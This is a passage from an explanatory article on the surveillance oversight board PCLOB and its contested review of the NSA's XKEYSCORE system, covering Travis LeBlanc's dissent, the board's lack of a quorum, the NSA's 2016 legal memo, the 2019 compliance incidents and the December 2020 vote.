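In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members: Felten, LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. Felten and LeBlanc sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold while the government appealed. The removals left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. She was still the only member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

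Without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations like the seven on XKEYSCORE, but its staff can still publish reports. A spokesperson told Nextgov that they do so under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. Staff reports have had some influence before, as the advice on the CIA's second activity did, but they lack the separate statements in which members from different parties explain their disagreements. Felten and LeBlanc's proposals on tagging came from such a disagreement.

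Recent reports by the board's staff cover facial recognition at airports, the FBI's use of open-source information, the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats, and government efforts against disinformation on social media. Another examines how agencies implemented Executive Order 14086 and concludes that they successfully updated their policies. This report is the closest in subject to XKEYSCORE because the order covers signals intelligence, but PCLOB describes it as a review of policies, procedures and training. No entry on the board's list describes a return to XKEYSCORE.

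The most contested new report covers Section 702, which staff judged to be one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. Wyden accused Williams of calling for "more warrantless spying on Americans" and said nobody should fall for it. But the report contains the kind of evidence that is missing for XKEYSCORE. According to a summary in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the FBI's searches for US persons fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the FBI complied with the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time.

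The Section 702 report also shows how much such figures depend on what counts as a search. FBI agents could use a drop-down menu to narrow their search results to particular people, some of whom could be Americans. At first nobody treated using the menu as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided it was one, and the FBI now records it. A similar question applies to XKEYSCORE, because an analyst can start with a broad search and then open one American's message from the results. The NSA has not published a count of XKEYSCORE searches for US persons or publicly explained which of those steps it would count.

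## Why did Travis LeBlanc vote against the XKEYSCORE report, and what was the reply?

LeBlanc thought that the board had described XKEYSCORE without really examining it, and that the majority had approved the report before it was finished. Adam Klein, the board's Republican chairman at the time, defended the report as detailed and comprehensive, and the NSA said its lawyers had reviewed the system properly. The public record mostly supports LeBlanc on what the board left out, but it contains much less information about whether the NSA's violations were serious.

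LeBlanc, a lawyer who had run the Federal Communications Commission's enforcement bureau, was a Democratic member of the board appointed by President Trump. He explained his objections in a ten-page statement dated March 12, 2021, which the board released with redactions on June 29. The *Washington Post* reported the story first, and Savage's New York Times article, *Privacy Watchdog Board's Secret Report on N.S.A. System Fell Short, Member Says* (2021), followed the same day. LeBlanc's best-known criticism is that the report "reads more like a book report" than an independent analysis. In a *Post* interview quoted by The CyberWire, he said he was most concerned about a powerful program that "still has no judicial oversight," with inadequate legal analysis and serious compliance problems.

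### Searching without collection

LeBlanc's broadest objection was that the board had studied how analysts search the data but not how the NSA collects it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes him as arguing that collection and querying each deserve their own legal analysis, training, compliance checks and audits. emptywheel read him as strongly implying that some NSA activities lead to collection inside the United States. The New York Times reported that he called some of the collection problematic but gave no details.

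Klein replied that the board had gathered information on collection and had asked "hard questions" about where and how it happened. LeBlanc answered that the report included only "minimal" information about collection, and that nobody had tried to analyze it. Both men could be right, since the board could have asked about collection and left most of what it learned out of the report. But the report is what Congress received, and the visible parts of the record fit LeBlanc's description. None of the seven recommendations is about collection, and the board's summary in the capstone report calls XKEYSCORE "an intelligence analysis tool."

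There is a practical case for the narrower scope, because XKEYSCORE draws on many collection sites and programs, and reviewing them all might have taken another six years. But a review of searching alone would miss the NSA's decisions about what to copy and how long to keep it, which are made before an analyst types a query.

### Algorithms

LeBlanc also wanted the board to examine artificial intelligence and machine learning. The Markup's *Raising the Alarm (Again) on NSA Domestic Spying* (2021) quotes his list of topics, which includes how the NSA tags data, how it weights different data, and which communications it prioritizes. He mentioned "black boxes" too, meaning systems whose results are hard to explain. Vice's *XKEYSCORE Spy Program Revealed by Snowden Still a Problem* reports that he faulted the board for not addressing possible algorithmic bias.

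The leaked documents are of limited help here because the newest are from 2013. The fingerprints they describe are rules that people wrote, so a reviewer could read the Airblue rule and see why it tagged a particular ticket. A model that has learned from examples may have no such rule to read, and the reviewer would have to test it on many messages to find out what it tends to select. FedScoop reports that LeBlanc's concern arose from XKEYSCORE's use of machine learning, but the public doesn't know what the NSA used the machine learning for.

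Bias doesn't require machine learning, though. The NSA's 2008 slides suggested looking for people whose language is out of place for their region. That would pick out a courier hiding abroad, but also migrants, aid workers and exchange students. The board could have measured this problem by sampling the people a rule flagged and counting how many were of no intelligence interest.

Neither Klein nor the NSA addressed this objection in their published replies, and none of the seven recommendations is specifically about algorithms. LeBlanc is probably right that the board neglected the subject, but outsiders can't be certain because the redacted pages may discuss it.

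### Costs and benefits

LeBlanc also thought the board had failed to ask whether XKEYSCORE was worth having. FedScoop reports that he thought a proper assessment would cover how many people the system affected, how much data the NSA collected and analyzed, how the NSA shared that data, and how many lives the system saved and attacks it stopped. emptywheel points out that the board's three earlier surveillance reports had looked at effectiveness.

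In the capstone report, the board said it had assessed the value of the activities it studied. That seems to contradict LeBlanc, but "assessed" could mean anything from listening to NSA staff describe successes to checking the files behind them. The capstone's passage on XKEYSCORE mentions guidance, training and compliance, but not value. The omission looks worse beside the board's review of the CIA's financial data, which found that the CIA had no systematic assessment of value and recommended changes. None of the XKEYSCORE recommendations calls for such changes.

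In a 2013 statement, the NSA repeated its 2008 slides' figure of over 300 captured terrorists. The figure was 12 years old when the board voted. We also can't tell from it how many of those terrorists the NSA would have found anyway, for example by searching for e-mail addresses it already knew. EFF also asked whether the NSA could have got the information in another way.

Some of LeBlanc's questions would be very hard to answer. An intelligence report often draws on several sources, so nobody can say that one search tool saved a particular number of lives. But the board could have picked 20 or 30 successful cases and asked what analysts would have missed without XKEYSCORE. Unlike outsiders, its members had the clearances to do that.

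### The 13-page memo

The NSA's Office of General Counsel wrote the 13-page memo in January 2016, after the board asked in 2015 for any legal analysis by the NSA or the Justice Department. The leaked slides show that the system was already in wide use in 2008, so if the memo was the first written analysis, it came at least eight years late.

LeBlanc also thought the memo was out of date. According to the passages that emptywheel quotes, NSA lawyers relied on three older Supreme Court decisions and two Justice Department memos from the 1980s to argue that XKEYSCORE complies with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The three decisions are:

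- *Katz v. United States* (1967), which held that listening in on a call from a public phone booth was a search, because the caller could reasonably expect privacy
- *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held that people have no such expectation about the numbers they dial, because they give them to the phone company
- *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), which held that the amendment did not cover a US search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico

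Lawyers could plausibly build an argument from these. Foreigners abroad and much of the metadata have little or no protection. But the Chicago woman in the invented courier case is an American, and the NSA copied the content of her e-mail, so the lawyers would need a further argument to cover her.

LeBlanc named four newer cases that the memo did not consider, three of which were available to the NSA's lawyers in January 2016. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that tracking a man's car by GPS for a month was a search, partly because a month of movements reveals much more than a single trip. The Supreme Court reviewed the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and also found a search, on the narrower ground that the police had attached a device to the car. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to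 search the phone of someone they arrest, in part because a phone holds so much information.

The Supreme Court decided the fourth case, *Carpenter v. United States*, in June 2018, so the January 2016 memo could not have cited it. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company, which limits the reasoning in *Smith*. The case is relevant only to LeBlanc's separate complaint that the NSA had not updated the memo since 2016.

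All four cases involved police work inside the United States, so they don't show that XKEYSCORE is unconstitutional. NSA lawyers might have had good reasons to think the cases don't apply to foreign intelligence. But a careful memo would have explained those reasons, because the cases deal with what large amounts of digital data can reveal about a person, which is the obvious legal worry about XKEYSCORE.

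An NSA spokesperson told FedScoop that it was "not accurate" to suggest the agency had done no full legal analysis before the board asked, and that it had "conducted appropriate legal reviews." LeBlanc reported in a footnote that the NSA had told the board in 2021 about analyses older than the 2016 memo. The board pressed for these "purported" documents, as he called them, but received none. FedScoop asked the NSA how many there were and why it had withheld them, but got no answer before publication.

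LeBlanc was careful to base his charge on "the documents that have been provided to the Board," so the NSA could still be telling the truth about its earlier work. But the NSA could have settled the matter by showing the board one of the older analyses, and secrecy is a weak excuse for not doing so because the board members hold clearances. The board's first recommendation was about legal analysis, which suggests that the members who supported the report weren't fully satisfied either.

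### The 2019 compliance incidents

In November 2020, about a month before the vote, the board learned of compliance reports about the use of XKEYSCORE in 2019. The released version of LeBlanc's statement hides how many there were. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by emptywheel, reported that there were "hundreds of compliance incidents" and that most of them counted as questionable intelligence activities. It cited US officials who spoke anonymously because the details are classified.

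The category requires only a reason to believe that someone broke a rule, and the rule can be a Defense Department policy. The count could therefore include an analyst who broke an internal policy without breaking any law, or one whom investigators later cleared. Vice and FedScoop made the category sound worse than it is by treating it as another term for illegal surveillance or improper review of someone's communications.

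A US official told The New York Times that the incidents were relatively minor and that none pointed to a systemic problem. As an example, the official described an analyst who mistyped a name and pulled up information about the wrong person. This is plausible, since people who run a very large number of searches will make some mistakes. But the public doesn't know how many searches NSA analysts ran in 2019, one harmless example doesn't tell us much about hundreds of incidents, and the official was anonymous.

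LeBlanc complained that the board "did not request specific information" about the reports. Klein said, more generally, that the board had asked hard questions about compliance and oversight mechanisms. A board can ask how an audit system works without reading the cases it has found. Reading a sample would have been the most direct way to find out whether the incidents were mostly typing errors, and might have taken only a few weeks.

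According to The New York Times, LeBlanc objected that the NSA had no training on privacy and civil liberties specifically for XKEYSCORE. The NSA had said in 2013 that staff had to complete training before they got access to XKEYSCORE and repeat it regularly. The US official replied to LeBlanc that analysts already learned the privacy and civil liberties rules before using any system, but said the NSA was adding a lesson on XKEYSCORE because of the board's recommendation.

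### The December 2020 vote

According to LeBlanc's statement, the board spent several hours of its December 2020 meeting discussing changes that the report and its recommendations still needed. He expected members to make the changes, read the new version and write their own statements before voting, but the majority held the vote at that meeting. LeBlanc said they did so because one member, Aditya Bamzai, had a term that ran out at the end of the month. Bamzai circulated his own statement on the evening of December 21.

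The board approved the report by voice vote, and several officials told The New York Times that there was no recorded opposition. They said LeBlanc told the board's general counsel the next day to record his vote as a no. LeBlanc said he had abstained and was "shocked" that the vote was happening. In both accounts, he seems to have formally opposed the report only after the meeting.

A new board convened in January 2021 without Bamzai. LeBlanc repeatedly asked it to vote on the final text and the members' statements but did not get that vote. He objected in particular to the report going out with a statement from Bamzai, who was no longer a member, and called the arrangement a "legal fiction." In March the board delivered the report to Congress and executive branch officials in classified briefings. FedScoop conflates the vote with the report's delivery when it describes LeBlanc as voting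 against the report's release in March.

Approving a report before it is revised can be reasonable if the changes are small, but several hours of discussion suggests that these were not all small. Klein answered that the report reflected "six years of work by board staff and multiple iterations of board members" and called it "highly factual, substantive and apolitical." He had a fair point about the amount of work, but a long project can still be rushed at the end. In his published remarks, Klein didn't explain why the vote couldn't wait for the revisions.

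emptywheel suspected a worse motive, suggesting that Klein may have deliberately protected the NSA from scrutiny of the 2019 incidents. The evidence for this is mainly the timing, and Bamzai's departure explains the timing just as well. The majority had an ordinary reason to hurry, because it was about to lose its majority. The board had also gone without a quorum for much of 2017 and 2018, so members may have been wary of leaving an old project for their successors.

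The majority voted to leave out the extra recommendations from LeBlanc and Felten, including the one on tagging Americans' data, and has not publicly explained why. Tagging poses difficulties, so the members may have had good reasons, but a short written explanation would have let the report's readers judge for themselves.

LeBlanc also called the board's failure to seek declassification "inexcusable," according to EFF. He had a strong case, because the law requires the board to publish what it can, and the redacted version released in 2024 proves that at least some of the text could be public. An earlier request might not have achieved much more, since the intelligence agencies would still have decided what to redact, but the board could have asked before sending the report to Congress.

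### Outside reactions

EFF shared LeBlanc's concerns and called his statement "justified, scathing, and unprecedented." It called the board's work on XKEYSCORE "a new low," worse than the 2014 report on Section 702, which it had also sharply disagreed with. But EFF was judging the classified report from LeBlanc's account and the short capstone, so its agreement isn't independent evidence that he described the report fairly. Goitein's complaint in April that the capstone assessed nothing new was also based on the public document.

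The New York Times noted at the time that the report's secrecy made the rival accounts hard to assess. The heavily redacted 2024 release did little to change that.
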